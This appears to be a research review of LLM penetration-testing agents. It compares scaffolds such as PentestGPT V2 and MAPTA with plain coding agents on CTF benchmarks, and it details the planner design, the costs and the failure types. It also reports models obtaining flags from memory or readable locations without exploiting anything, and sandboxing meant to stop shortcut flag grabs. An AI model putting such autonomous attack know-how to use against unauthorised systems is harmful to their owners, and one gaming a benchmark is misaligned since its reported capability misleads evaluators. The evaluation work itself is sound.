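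Palisade's ReAct agent solved 71 tasks in one attempt without a planner, close to EnIGMA's 72 and CTFAgent's 73. Wei and colleagues list EnIGMA among the evaluations that did not use repeated attempts. The models differed, and the ReAct agent had 15 fewer tasks to try, so these totals don't isolate the effect of the scaffold. But they support a more modest conclusion than the headline comparison of 95% against 72%, which is that a simple loop could roughly match the specialized scaffolds, and five attempts and a plan then put it ahead.

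Research on coding agents had the same problem with baselines. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) found no significant difference in accuracy between the best complex agent and simply retrying. Its authors knew of no paper proposing a complex agent for HumanEval that had tested it against any of three simple baselines, and they argue that the missing comparisons led people to credit planning and reflection for the gains.

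So reasoning training can't fully explain why scaffolds became less useful. In 2024, a model without it solved nearly all of a benchmark on which specialized scaffolds had recently set the record, mostly because it had the right tools and could see its own output. Any fall in the gain from scaffolds between 2023 and 2026 will partly reflect better baselines, such as the coding agents that Dhakal and colleagues use as a control for 2026 models. PentestGPT's gain is less likely to reflect a weak baseline, since its baseline had the same tools.

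### Easy tasks, public solutions and five attempts

InterCode-CTF is a poor test of the problems that scaffolds were meant to solve. The ReAct&Plan agent finished many tasks in one or two turns, so a separate memory or manager could have helped little. After the exclusions, only three of the 85 tasks involved attacking a program or a website. An agent that does well here may still lose track of a network with many machines.

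Solutions to picoCTF exercises are also public, and Turtayev and colleagues suspected that the models had seen some of them. An agent running on GPT-3.5 sometimes produced the flag for a different task, and in one case an agent used a web address from another exercise. To check, the researchers told the agent to submit flags without solving anything. It got nine right, seven of them within two turns. Excluding all nine would still leave a success rate of 95% (72 of 76), but the check can't detect a model that remembers the method and not the flag. Memory is a weaker explanation for the improvement from 26 to 71, since GPT-4o had the same training data in both runs.

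A later audit, *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026), raises a different doubt about whether capturing a flag shows that an agent exploited the challenge. It ran six recent models in a planner–executor scaffold and traced how they obtained each flag. On InterCode-CTF, the typical model recovered the flag in 79% of runs, but only 64% of those recoveries followed a demonstrated exploit. Models seem to have rarely recalled flags from memory. Across four benchmarks, human reviewers examined 127 flags that first appeared in a model's reasoning and attributed nine to memory. More often, the flag was somewhere the agent could read it directly, which is less surprising in exercises for beginners.

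Allowing five attempts also limits how far the result applies to real systems. Each attempt started from a fresh copy of the task, and the agent could tell at once whether it had succeeded. Wei and colleagues point out that many real systems can't be reset like this, since a login page, for example, may lock the account after several failures. For such targets, the relevant scores are the single-attempt ones, 71 and 76. Turtayev and colleagues report no costs, so it's also unclear whether five attempts by the plain agent cost more than one run of a specialized scaffold.

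Newer models no longer need the retries. In February 2026, Inspect Evals ran 78 of the tasks once each in a simple tool loop that allowed up to three wrong flags. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 93.6% and GPT-5.1 solved 89.7%, which leaves little room for a scaffold to improve the score.

Researchers have moved on to harder tests, including the 40 professional-level tasks in *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), the live competitions in *CTFusion* (2026), and the ten challenges with partial credit in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), where the best model averaged 35%. Cybench also has little room left to measure improvement, since *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of its hard variant.

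## Older frameworks re-run with thinking off and on, and PentestGPT V2

Running an old framework on a newer model shows whether its design still matters once the model improves. Deng and colleagues (2026) re-ran five older frameworks on several models, then tested four of them with thinking mode off and on. The second comparison more directly tests whether reasoning can replace a scaffold, because the underlying model stays the same. They also introduced their own new scaffold, PentestGPT V2, which scored far above the older ones.

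### Five older frameworks on newer models

Deng and colleagues considered 28 systems, found ten that met their criteria, and ran five: PentestGPT, PentestAgent, VulnBot, Cochise and AutoPT. AutoPT, from 2024, is a single agent whose program controls when it may move from one phase of the test to the next. They ran each framework on GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 with its default settings and reported the best of three trials.

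On the XBOW benchmark, the frameworks scored 27% to 39% with GPT-4o and 40% to 49% with GPT-5. The researchers conclude that performance differences between architectures shrink as models improve, and that the old components were workarounds for the limits of 2023 models. But the gap between the best and worst frameworks fell only from 12 points to 9. It halved relative to the worst framework's score, but hardly changed as a share of that framework's failures. With Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, the gap was also 9 points.

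The gap in points narrowed only because of VulnBot, which scored highest with GPT-4o but gained just 6 points from the switch to GPT-5. The other four frameworks gained between 9 and 15. Without VulnBot, the gap would have grown from 7 points to 9.

Deng and colleagues report the same convergence on the 13 practice machines from the original PentestGPT study. They report that frameworks broke into four to six machines with GPT-4o and seven to eight with GPT-5. The GPT-5 range excludes Cochise, a specialist in Active Directory networks that broke into four machines with every model. In the later experiment with newer models, the best and worst of the other four frameworks were two machines apart in every setting, the same gap as with GPT-4o.

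Even if the frameworks' scores clearly converged, the frameworks could still be useful, because they might all help by about the same amount. Checking this would require comparing them with a plain agent on the same models.

### Thinking off and on

The main experiment used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The team left out Cochise because of its specialization and added PentestGPT V2. The scores on the XBOW benchmark, in percent, were:

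| Framework | GPT-5.2, off | GPT-5.2, on | Opus 4.5, off | Opus 4.5, on | Gemini 3 Pro, off | Gemini 3 Pro, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPT | 43 | 50 | 44 | 51 | 38 | 45 |
| PentestGPT | 45 | 53 | 47 | 54 | 41 | 48 |
| VulnBot | 48 | 56 | 50 | 58 | 43 | 51 |
| PentestAgent | 52 | 61 | 54 | 60 | 46 | 54 |
| Gap among these four, in points | 9 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| PentestGPT V2 | 76 | 85 | 81 | 91 | 76 | 79 |
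| V2's lead over PentestAgent, in points | 24 | 24 | 27 | 31 | 30 | 25 |

Turning thinking on added six to nine points to each of the four older frameworks, and the gap among them stayed about the same. If thinking served the same function as a framework's planner, it should have reduced the advantage of the better frameworks. Scores varied by two to three points between trials, so the small changes in the gap mean little. But the four frameworks ranked in the same order in all six settings, which would be unlikely if the differences between them were only noise.

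PentestGPT V2 kept its lead too. On GPT-5.2, it was 24 points ahead of PentestAgent both with thinking off and with thinking on. As a share of PentestAgent's failures, that lead grew from 50% to 62%. On Opus 4.5, V2's lead grew by either measure. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro, where V2 gained only three points from thinking and its lead fell from 30 points to 25. The three-point gain also contradicts the researchers' statement that thinking added 6 to 10 points to every system.

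On this benchmark, the choice of framework mattered more than thinking. Replacing PentestAgent with V2 on GPT-5.2 raised the score by 24 points, while turning on thinking in PentestAgent raised it by nine. Even with thinking off, V2 scored at least 76%, 15 points above any older framework's best result with thinking on.

The pattern is similar on the harder targets, but the numbers are much smaller. Thinking helped every framework break into one or two more of the 13 machines. On GOAD, the practice Windows network, it added at most one of the five hosts. The best older frameworks broke into nine machines and two hosts with thinking on, while V2 broke into 10 or 11 machines and three hosts with thinking off.

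The paper's headline comparison, 91% against 61%, is between V2 on Opus 4.5 and PentestAgent on GPT-5.2. The difference in models matters little, because PentestAgent scored 60% on Opus 4.5. The original table's caption describes the scores as means, but the text gives 91% as V2's best of three trials and 89% as its mean. PentestAgent's 61% was also its best trial, and its mean was 59%, so the gap is 30 points whether best trials or means are compared.

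### What "off" meant

Deng and colleagues do not list the exact thinking settings they used. GPT-5.2 can run without extended reasoning. Its lowest effort setting is "none", which is also the default, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.2*. In the guide, OpenAI advises developers who use that setting to ask the model to think or outline its steps before it answers.

The older frameworks already make the model deliberate. PentestGPT's reasoning module, for example, has the model write a task list and revise it after every result, and this planning continues when thinking is turned off. A plain agent has no planner, so it might gain more from thinking than the frameworks did. If so, a framework would add less value with thinking on, and the table above would not show this.

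Gemini 3 Pro apparently can't run with thinking off, so the Gemini columns probably compare less thinking with more. The documentation page *Gemini.Types.GenerationConfig.ThinkingConfig*, from the unofficial library GeminiEx, lists only "low" and "high" for that model. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* also gives "low" as the lowest setting, but for the later Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, may also have affected the Gemini results. Deng and colleagues set it to zero when they re-ran the older frameworks and followed the same method in the main experiment. Google strongly recommends leaving it at 1.0 for Gemini 3, because lower values can cause loops or weaken reasoning. The GPT-5.2 results are the easiest to interpret, because that model lets users turn reasoning off completely. Researchers can't repeat the comparison on every newer model. OpenAI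 says GPT-6 Astra, for example, rejects requests with reasoning set to "none".

### Two kinds of failure

To learn why the older frameworks failed, two researchers on the team read 200 logs of unsuccessful attempts, 40 from each of the five frameworks. They independently sorted the logs by cause of failure, then settled disagreements by discussion.

In 42% of the logs, the agent had the right idea but could not carry it out, which Deng and colleagues call a Type A failure. For example, an agent might identify a weakness in a login form but write the command incorrectly or lack the tool to exploit it. Missing tools and faulty commands accounted for 26% of all the logs, and misread output and gaps in knowledge accounted for the other 16%.

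In the remaining 58%, called Type B failures, the agent had the tools and knowledge it needed but managed the attack poorly. In 18% of the logs, it forgot something it had found, such as a password. In 16%, it committed to one line of attack too early and missed easier ones. In 12%, it kept gathering information and never acted on it. In another 12%, it completed separate stages of an attack but failed to connect them.

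Most failures on the short tasks in the XBOW benchmark were Type A (68%), while most on the longer tasks in GOAD were Type B (79%). The researchers trace Type B failures to a single cause: the agents could not judge how difficult a path was while they were on it, so they didn't know when to give up.

The evidence for this division is mixed. To check Type A, the team gave PentestGPT the tool documentation and instructions it lacked, and its XBOW score rose from 27% to 38%, so better tooling does fix some failures. But if 68% of the failures were Type A and tooling could fix them all, the score could have risen by about 50 points. Documentation is only part of good tooling, so the test doesn't refute the 68% estimate, but it leaves most of it unconfirmed.

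The evidence for the proposed cause of Type B failures is harder to assess because Deng and colleagues don't describe the experiment behind it. Their introduction reports that difficulty estimates cut the Type B failure rate from 58% to 27% and left the Type A rate unchanged. They also don't break down the 200 logs by model, so we can't tell from the logs whether reasoning models get lost less often than GPT-4o, which is what defenders and critics of a planner disagree about.

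### How PentestGPT V2 works

PentestGPT V2 picks a branch of the attack to work on, estimates its difficulty, and decides whether to gather more information or attempt an exploit. It then runs the necessary tools and records the results before picking the next branch.

The tool layer is meant to prevent Type A failures. It connects the model to 38 security tools, checks inputs against each tool's specification before running it, and converts the output into a standard form. Ready-made procedures, called skills, combine several tools and switch to an alternative if one fails. When the agent encounters an unfamiliar service, the program retrieves documentation about it. The team excluded published solutions to practice machines so that the agent could not look up the answers.

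The planner scores the difficulty of each branch with an index that combines four quantities, all between 0 and 1:

- H is the estimated number of steps left, compared with the other active branches.
- E is the strength of the evidence. A working password counts as 1.0, a confirmed weakness with a known exploit as 0.8, a plausible guess as 0.5 and a speculative one as 0.3. The program averages these values along the branch.
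- C is the share of the model's context window in use.
- S is the success rate on the branch so far, adjusted so that one or two early results do not push it to an extreme.

The index is 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S), and a higher value means a harder branch. Above 0.6, the agent gathers more information. Below 0.3, it attempts the exploit. In between, the model receives the scores and chooses what to do.

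Suppose the agent has found a service on one branch but no known weakness in it, expects a long attack, and has mostly failed so far. On another branch, it has a working password and a confirmed weakness, and expects to need only a few more steps.

| Term | Unknown service (H 0.8, E 0.3, C 0.5, S 0.2) | Working password (H 0.2, E 0.9, C 0.5, S 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3H | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 0.3(1 − E) | 0.21 | 0.03 |
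| 0.2C | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.2(1 − S) | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Index | 0.71 | 0.27 |

The agent would gather more information about the unknown service and commit to the attack with the password.

H measures difficulty only relative to the other active branches, because the program rescales the estimates so that the longest branch gets 1 and the shortest gets 0. The team chose this method after a pilot study of 50 logs, in which the model's estimates were off by 4.2 steps on average but ranked the branches fairly well. C describes the state of the agent rather than the difficulty of the target. If the context window were 70% full instead of 50%, the index for the password branch would rise to 0.31, and the agent would no longer commit automatically.

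The tree search selects which branch to work on. PentestGPT kept its task tree as text that the model had to rewrite, and He and colleagues note that this tree made parallel tasks or a return to an earlier point difficult to represent. In V2, the program stores the tree outside the model and updates it by fixed rules. Each branch has a promise score, the estimated chance that it will lead to a successful exploit. After each action, the new score is 70% of the old one plus 30% of a value for the result, which is 1 for success, 0.5 for partial success and 0.1 for failure. A score of 0.6 would rise to 0.72 after a success and fall to 0.45 after a failure.

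The program picks the branch with the highest value of promise + √2 × √(ln N / n) − 0.5 × index, where N is the total number of actions so far and n is the number on that branch. The middle term favors branches the agent has tried less. Suppose both branches in the example have a promise of 0.6, and the agent has taken 20 actions in total, including five on the unknown service and ten on the password. The unknown service scores 1.34 and the password 1.24, so the program returns to the unknown service even though it is the harder branch. If both branches had the same number of actions, the password would score 0.22 higher.

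If a branch's index stays above 0.8 after three attempts, the program drops the branch. A password found elsewhere can bring it back. When the agent breaks into a machine, that machine becomes the start of a new set of branches.

The memory is a database of the machines, services, passwords, open sessions and weaknesses that the agent has found. For each step, the program gives the model the history of the current branch, the relevant facts from the database and short summaries of neighboring branches. It starts compressing this material when the context window is 40% full and removes older parts above 70%. GPT-5.2's window holds 400,000 tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.2*, so compression would start at 160,000. The 40% threshold comes from tests on GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models in the main experiment are newer and may handle a fuller window better.

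### What each part added

Deng and colleagues measured the value of the parts by adding them one at a time to a basic agent that had a command line and reacted to each result. They used GPT-5.2 with thinking on.

| Version | XBOW (%) | Practice machines (of 13) | GOAD hosts (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 54 | 8 | 2 |
| With tool layer | 68 | 9 | 2 |
| With difficulty index and tree search as well | 77 | 11 | 3 |
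| With memory as well (full V2) | 85 | 12 | 4 |

On the short XBOW tasks, the tool layer, built around better tool use and retrieved documentation, gave a 2025 reasoning model its largest gain, 14 points. This fits poorly with the researchers' view that weaknesses in tool use and domain knowledge fade as models improve, and with their description of retrieved tool documentation in older frameworks as a workaround. He and colleagues take the opposite view of tools. They attribute about a fifth of failures in published tests to faulty tool calls and treat reliable tool use as an engineering problem that a better model won't solve by itself.

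On GOAD, the tool layer added nothing, while search and memory added one host each. This fits the idea that long attacks fail because of poor planning and forgetting, although each gain was only one host in one practice network. The full version captured the same four hosts in all three trials with GPT-5.2, and also captured four with Opus 4.5. It found a way into the fifth, the main domain controller, but ran out of tokens before completing the attack.

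The team added the parts in a fixed order, so the table doesn't show how much each part helps on its own. Memory might have added more without the tree search, which also keeps records outside the model, or less without the tool layer. The table also reports the difficulty index and the tree search together, so it can't support the paper's conclusion that the index helps beyond the tree search.

In a smaller test that does address that point, using GPT-4o on 30 logs, V2 completed 73.8% of sub-tasks with the difficulty penalty in the formula for picking branches and 68.4% without it. Changing the weights inside the index had less effect, with scores between 70.8% and 73.8%. These gains may be somewhat overstated, since the team picked the settings that did best on the same logs.

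The agent's behavior did change in the intended direction. On the practice machines, the original PentestGPT went an average of 12.4 steps down a path before switching, compared with 5.1 for V2, which explored more than twice as many branches. On one hard machine, PentestGPT obtained password hashes, the scrambled form in which systems store passwords, and failed to crack them 47 times. V2 also failed at first, but the rising difficulty score led it to look for other ways past the login, and the retrieved documentation described one that worked.

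The same rule caused V2 to fail on one practice machine, the only one it didn't capture. The machine used a custom protocol with no public documentation. V2 found the right service but dropped the branch after three failed attempts. The index can't distinguish a path that needs an original idea from a dead end.

V2's lead on the XBOW benchmark does not seem to come from making more model calls. It made a median of 12 calls per task, while the older frameworks averaged 15.6. On GOAD, however, it made 18% more calls than they did. Its median cost was $0.18 for an XBOW task, $4.20 for a practice machine and $28.50 for GOAD.

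These cost figures are hard to reconcile with the $2,760 total that Deng and colleagues estimate. At those prices, one pass through all three benchmarks would cost about $102, so the experiment's 90 passes (five frameworks × six model settings × three trials) would cost about $9,200. Cheaper models and runs without thinking could explain some of the difference. Deng and colleagues don't report a common spending limit, so frameworks running the same model may have had different budgets.

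The team also entered V2 in a live HackTheBox season between May and August 2025, when no solutions to the machines were public. Running on Claude Opus 4.1, V2 broke into 10 of 13 machines and ranked in the top 100 of 8,036 active participants. It broke into all eight easy and medium machines, two of the three hard ones and neither of the two in the highest difficulty category. This is good evidence that V2 works on unfamiliar targets, but the team did not enter a plain agent for comparison.

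### The missing plain agent

The main experiment did not include a plain agent as a baseline. PentestGPT V2 beat older frameworks by 24 to 31 points, but those frameworks may have been no better than a simple loop by then. The closest thing to a plain agent is the basic version of V2 that the team used to test V2's components. It ran on GPT-5.2 with thinking on, so its scores are comparable to those of the older frameworks in the same setting.

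| Agent | XBOW (%) | Practice machines (of 13) | GOAD hosts (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 54 | 8 | 2 |
| AutoPT | 50 | 7 | 1 |
| PentestGPT | 53 | 8 | 1 |
| VulnBot | 56 | 9 | 2 |
| PentestAgent | 61 | 9 | 2 |

The basic agent beat two of the four frameworks on the XBOW benchmark and trailed the other two by two and seven points. No framework beat it by more than one practice machine, and none beat it on GOAD. These results support the researchers' claim about older designs better than the convergence among the frameworks does. With a current reasoning model, most of the benefit of PentestGPT and AutoPT seems to be gone, and PentestAgent's remaining gain is well below the 20 or so points that early frameworks typically added.

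In 2023, PentestGPT broke into three more of the 13 practice machines than bare GPT-4 did. In the 2026 tests on the same machines, which used GPT-5.2, it broke into as many as the basic agent did. The two results aren't fully comparable, because a person ran the commands in 2023 and the 2026 scores varied by about one machine between trials.

Reasoning may not be the cause of that decline. Deng and colleagues did not test the basic agent with thinking off, or on GPT-4o. If it had scored far below the frameworks with thinking off and caught up with thinking on, reasoning would be the obvious explanation. If it had already matched them with thinking off, the cause would be other improvements in the model, such as better knowledge of security tools.

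PentestGPT V2 beat the basic agent by 31 points on the XBOW benchmark, a much larger margin than the older frameworks achieved. But the basic agent was a weak baseline. Its sliding window kept only the most recent part of the history, so it would lose early findings on a long task. Turtayev and colleagues found in 2024 that a simple loop improved greatly once it had its full history and better tools. Some of the eight points that memory added on XBOW may therefore have come from removing a limit that a good plain agent would not have. When Dhakal and colleagues ran the coding agent Codex on GPT-5.2, it came within about five points of V2's published score, so most of the 31 points may not require a security scaffold.

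PentestGPT's developers have since moved their software toward coding agents. By default, the released version uses Claude Code or Codex in three stages: gathering information, exploiting the target and writing up the solution. The 2023 design remains as a "legacy" mode, according to the project description by Deng and colleagues.

A message accompanying a 2026 update to the PentestGPT code describes a direct test of these stages. The developers ran the three-stage version and a single call to the same coding agent on ten medium and hard XBOW targets, using the same four models and prompt material for both. The three-stage version solved 21 of the 40 cases and the single call solved 22. On the two OpenAI models, the single call also used about 40% fewer tokens.

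Claude Opus solved seven targets alone and five in stages, while Claude Sonnet solved four alone and six in stages, because it tended to run out of time alone. With ten targets per model, differences of two could easily be chance. But the stages produced no overall increase in solved cases, whereas a gain as large as those of the early frameworks would have meant about eight more across the 40. The test did not include V2's difficulty index or tree search, so it provides little evidence about them. The same update kept a separate framework in which a supervisor directs an executor and a database stores their progress, so the developers have not given up on scaffolds for longer work.

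## A default coding agent against MAPTA and PentestGPT V2

Deng and colleagues compared PentestGPT V2 with older frameworks and with a stripped-down version of itself, but not with a good plain agent. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary made that comparison in *Baselines Before Architecture* (July 2026). They ran three ordinary coding agents on the XBOW benchmark and compared the best agent's score, from OpenAI's Codex, with the published scores of PentestGPT V2 and another security scaffold, MAPTA (Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI). On the same models, Codex scored within ten points of MAPTA and within about five of V2.

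### How the coding agents ran

The other two coding agents were OpenCode and Pi. Dhakal and colleagues ran all three with their default settings and added no security planner, roles or memory. Each agent used GPT-5, had the same access to the target application and could spend up to $0.75 per task. The researchers replaced the published flags with new random ones. They also blocked the agents from reaching the host computer and Docker, the software that runs the target applications, so the agents couldn't use that access to get a flag without attacking the application.

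Each agent attempted all 104 tasks twice. The researchers then tested Codex, which had solved the most tasks, with two security prompts. Finally, they ran Codex with its default prompt on GPT-5.2, with a limit of $1.50 per task, and on GPT-5.5, with a limit of $5. The seven configurations made 1,456 attempts in total.

They did not run either security scaffold themselves, so any comparison with MAPTA or V2 combines results from different laboratories. The coding agents can be compared closely with each other.

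### MAPTA's three roles

*Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (David and Gervais, 2025) describes a scaffold with three roles. A coordinator identifies possible weaknesses in the application and decides what to test first. It can run the tests itself or hand them to one or more sandbox agents. Each sandbox agent has its own context, so its command output does not fill up the coordinator's. The agents all work in the same container, an isolated environment that lasts for one job, so they can use files and login cookies that other agents obtain.

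When the coordinator finds what looks like a working attack, it passes the attack to a validation agent, which carries it out and reports whether it worked, with evidence. This step is meant to filter out weaknesses that look plausible but can't be exploited. The job ends when an attack passes the check or the budget runs out.

MAPTA did not use most of this design on the XBOW benchmark. David and Gervais ran only the coordinator, which executed its own commands and Python code, and a captured flag confirmed success in place of the validation agent. They thought a single agent was appropriate because the applications were relatively simple and came without source code. MAPTA therefore scored 76.9% (80 of 104 tasks) using one model with a command line and Python, which is close to a plain agent.

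David and Gervais also ran the full team on ten open-source applications, this time with access to the source code. The team found 19 vulnerabilities in six of them, at an average cost of $3.67 per application. They did not run the coordinator alone on those applications, so neither experiment measures what the other two roles add.

### What the two scaffolds gained over Codex

Codex solved 70 tasks in each of its two passes with GPT-5, an average of 67.3%. With GPT-5.2, it solved 84 and 82, an average of 79.8%. Dhakal and colleagues compared these averages with the published scores on the same models. The table also gives PentestGPT V2's mean score, because Deng and colleagues describe its 85% as the best of three trials.

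| Scaffold | Model | Scaffold (%) | Codex (%) | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPTA | GPT-5 | 76.9 | 67.3 | 9.6 | 29% |
| PentestGPT V2, best trial | GPT-5.2 | 85.0 | 79.8 | 5.2 | 26% |
| PentestGPT V2, mean | GPT-5.2 | 83 | 79.8 | 3 | 16% |

The gains of 9.6 and 5.2 points come from different scaffolds, so the drop does not show that scaffolds help less as models improve. Nobody has published a score for MAPTA on GPT-5.2, and it might have kept its whole lead there. Based on the published scores, the two scaffolds also removed almost the same share of the default agent's failures, 29% and 26%. V2's share is lower if its mean score is used, but showing a trend would still require testing the same scaffold on both models.

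Chance could explain V2's lead but probably not all of MAPTA's. Codex solved the same number of tasks in both GPT-5 passes, but it solved 22 tasks in only one of them. That much variation implies that a single pass typically lands three or four tasks above or below the agent's long-run average. If MAPTA's results vary as much, luck alone would seldom produce a ten-task lead. V2's mean is only about three tasks ahead of Codex. V2's lead just clears the 5-point threshold that Dhakal and colleagues set for a practical difference when measured by its best trial, but not when measured by its mean.

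Dhakal and colleagues attribute MAPTA's lead to its design and suggest that better planning raised its score. Only the coordinator ran, so dividing the work among agents can't explain the lead. Reasoning effort could, since David and Gervais ran GPT-5 at high effort, while Dhakal and colleagues used medium. MAPTA also received a description of each challenge, which sometimes hinted at the vulnerability. If Codex got only the application's address, the descriptions gave MAPTA a further advantage.

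MAPTA did better than Codex with GPT-5 in some categories and worse in others. Both studies count 23 tasks that involve cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run a script in another visitor's browser. MAPTA solved 13 of them, while Codex averaged between 16 and 17. On the 13 tasks that involve template injection, which abuses the software that assembles a site's pages, MAPTA solved 11 and Codex averaged between six and seven. If MAPTA's only advantage were better planning, it would probably not have done worse on cross-site scripting, the largest category. Differences this large between categories suggest that the tools, instructions or test copies also mattered.

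### Two passes and what they cost

Codex's score was higher when solving a task in either of two passes counted as a success. By that count, Codex solved 81 tasks (77.9%) with GPT-5, one more than MAPTA. With GPT-5.2, it solved 92 (88.5%), compared with 85% for V2's best trial.

Codex with GPT-5 solved one more task than MAPTA, but its two passes cost $55.42, 2.6 times the $21.38 for MAPTA's single pass, so these totals don't show that retries can replace a scaffold at the same price. A single Codex pass also cost more than MAPTA's, at $27.71, or about 40 cents per solved task compared with MAPTA's 27 cents.

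MAPTA probably saved money by sending less text to the model at each step. It made about 25 tool calls per task, close to Codex's 24, but its pass used about 55 million tokens, compared with about 92 million for a Codex pass. Some of the difference may come from the standing instructions that a general coding agent has for many kinds of programming work.

Failed tasks cost more than solved ones for both agents. With GPT-5, Codex spent an average of $0.15 on each task it solved and $0.51 on each it failed. Failures accounted for about three fifths of its spending even though it solved two thirds of the tasks. Dhakal and colleagues write that MAPTA has no published cost breakdown by outcome, but David and Gervais report median costs of $0.07 for successes and $0.36 for failures. They suggest giving up after about 40 tool calls or $0.30, because longer attempts rarely succeeded. A similar limit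 could make a plain agent cheaper too.

PentestGPT V2 may well also be cheaper than Codex, but probably by less than the published figures suggest, because one is a median and the other is an average. V2's median cost was $0.18 per task with GPT-5.2. Codex averaged $0.49, which includes failures at $1.43 each, while its successes averaged $0.25. A small number of expensive failures raises an average but has little effect on a median, which mostly reflects the ordinary successful task.

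### Which plain agent?

The three coding agents scored very differently even though they ran the same model on the same tasks with the same spending limit. Codex averaged 67.3% in a single pass, OpenCode about 53% and Pi about 50%. Codex led OpenCode by about 14 points and Pi by about 17, and both gaps are larger than MAPTA's lead over Codex.

MAPTA's measured advantage therefore depends heavily on the baseline. It gains 9.6 points over Codex, but more than 23 over OpenCode and more than 26 over Pi. On the scale Dhakal and colleagues use, the last two gains would count as a substantial advantage for the scaffold. They would also be as large as the early frameworks' gains over GPT-4.

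Codex led partly because it kept going for longer. OpenCode and Pi spent an average of $0.17 on each task they failed, about a third of what Codex spent, and often stopped exploring sooner, which saved money but left less chance to recover from a bad start. Codex may also work better with GPT-5 because OpenAI develops both. Dhakal and colleagues ran only OpenAI's models, so the ranking could change with a model from another company.

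Although the spending limit was the same, actual spending was not. Two passes by OpenCode or Pi cost slightly less than one by Codex, which allows a rough comparison at similar prices:

| Agent on GPT-5 | Passes | Total cost | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPTA | 1 | $21.38 | 80 |
| Codex | 1 | $27.71 | 70 |
| OpenCode | 2 | $23.86 | 67 |
| Pi | 2 | $24.00 | 65 |

At similar total cost, the three coding agents are only five tasks apart, so much of Codex's lead in a single pass seems to come from using more of its budget. MAPTA's lead doesn't shrink in the same way, since it solved 10 to 15 more tasks than each coding agent for less money. That is the best evidence in its favor, but it doesn't support a multi-agent design because MAPTA ran as a single agent.

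The basic agent that Deng and colleagues used to test V2's components scored 26 points lower than Codex when both ran on GPT-5.2. The two were tested in different studies, so different budgets or settings may explain some of the gap.

### Security prompts lowered the score

Dhakal and colleagues also checked whether Codex only needed to be told how to do security work. They tried a detailed task prompt and a "whole-system prompt" while keeping the agent, model and spending limit the same.

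| Prompt | First pass | Second pass | Solved at least once | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex default | 70 | 70 | 81 | $27.71 |
| Detailed task prompt | 64 | 58 | 68 | $32.81 |
| Whole-system prompt | 60 | 68 | 75 | $32.28 |

The agent solved fewer tasks and cost more with either security prompt. The detailed prompt lowered the average by nine tasks, more than chance would usually produce. The whole-system prompt lowered it by six, but its two passes differed by eight tasks, so its effect is less certain.

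The experiment doesn't show why the prompts hurt performance. They may have conflicted with behavior that OpenAI had already built into Codex, or pushed the agent toward a fixed routine when the task needed a different approach. Different prompts might have helped. Still, the result weakens the assumption that expert instructions improve every security scaffold. Researchers who add such instructions along with a planner or memory also need to test the unmodified agent, because one part of the scaffold may be canceling out the gains from another.

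### Newer models in the same agent

Changing the model had a larger effect than either scaffold. Dhakal and colleagues kept Codex and its default prompt, and ran three OpenAI models:

| Model | Average in one pass (%) | Tasks solved in two passes | Cost per pass | Limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.3 | 81 | $27.71 | $0.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8 | 92 | $50.49 | $1.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 99 | $69.53 | $5.00 |

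Each new model raised Codex's score by 12.5 points. Codex failed 34 tasks per pass with GPT-5, an average of 21 with GPT-5.2 and eight with GPT-5.5. With GPT-5.5, it also scored above V2's best result, 91% with Claude Opus 4.5. A newer model can therefore quickly overtake an older scaffold, but this comparison doesn't show whether V2 would still help GPT-5.5.

The spending limit rose with each model, but the larger budget probably explains only a small part of the increase. GPT-5.5 solved 89 tasks for $0.75 or less each, more than GPT-5 solved in two passes combined, and 93 for $1.50 or less. This check is imperfect because an agent told it had a smaller budget might have worked differently. GPT-5.5 also used about a third as many tokens as GPT-5.2 over two passes, and half its attempts took less than a minute.

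All three are reasoning models, so the 25-point gain doesn't directly measure the effect of switching from non-reasoning to reasoning models. It also doesn't separate the effect of better reasoning from that of the models' other improvements.

GPT-5.5's score also leaves room for a scaffold to add at most 7.7 percentage points, or eight tasks per pass. Codex solved 93 tasks in both passes, six in only one of them and five in neither. A retry would therefore recover some of the eight, leaving about five tasks on which a planner or memory could show a benefit. PentestGPT V2 with Claude Opus 4.5 failed a similar number of tasks, nine. Deng and colleagues attribute four of those failures to blind injection, where the application never displays the result and the agent has to infer it from response times. The other five tasks needed unusual combinations of several attacks.

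A small test suggests that extra components may not help much with tasks like these. In *the XBOW benchmark methodology and verification* (2026), 0sec, a company that develops its own hacking agent, describes running the agent on 14 tasks it had found difficult. With access to the tasks' source code and its optional features turned off, the agent solved four in one run and three in another. Five other configurations with the source code and at least some features on solved between none and three. Some of those features were meant to reject false findings, but the company reports that they also rejected correct ones. It also stopped using a tree search that wasn't worth its overhead on such short tasks. Each configuration had only one attempt per task, so the differences could be luck, but the company had little reason to publish results that made its own features look unhelpful.

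### Codex and the older frameworks

Deng and colleagues ran five older frameworks on GPT-5 but did not test a plain agent, and the GPT-5 results for Codex also provide that comparison. Codex averaged 67.3%, while the frameworks scored 40% to 49%. The real gap may be larger, because the frameworks' scores are the best of three trials and Codex's is an average. The pattern is the same with GPT-5.2, where Codex averaged 79.8% and four of the frameworks scored between 50% and 61% with thinking on.

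If the two studies are comparable, the older frameworks had a negative scaffold gain on GPT-5. A framework can hold a capable model back by ending the attempt after a fixed number of steps, passing on a summary that omits the important detail, or offering fewer ways to write and run code than a coding agent does. VulnBot, for example, stopped after 15 steps in its original experiments, while Codex averaged about 24 tool calls per task.

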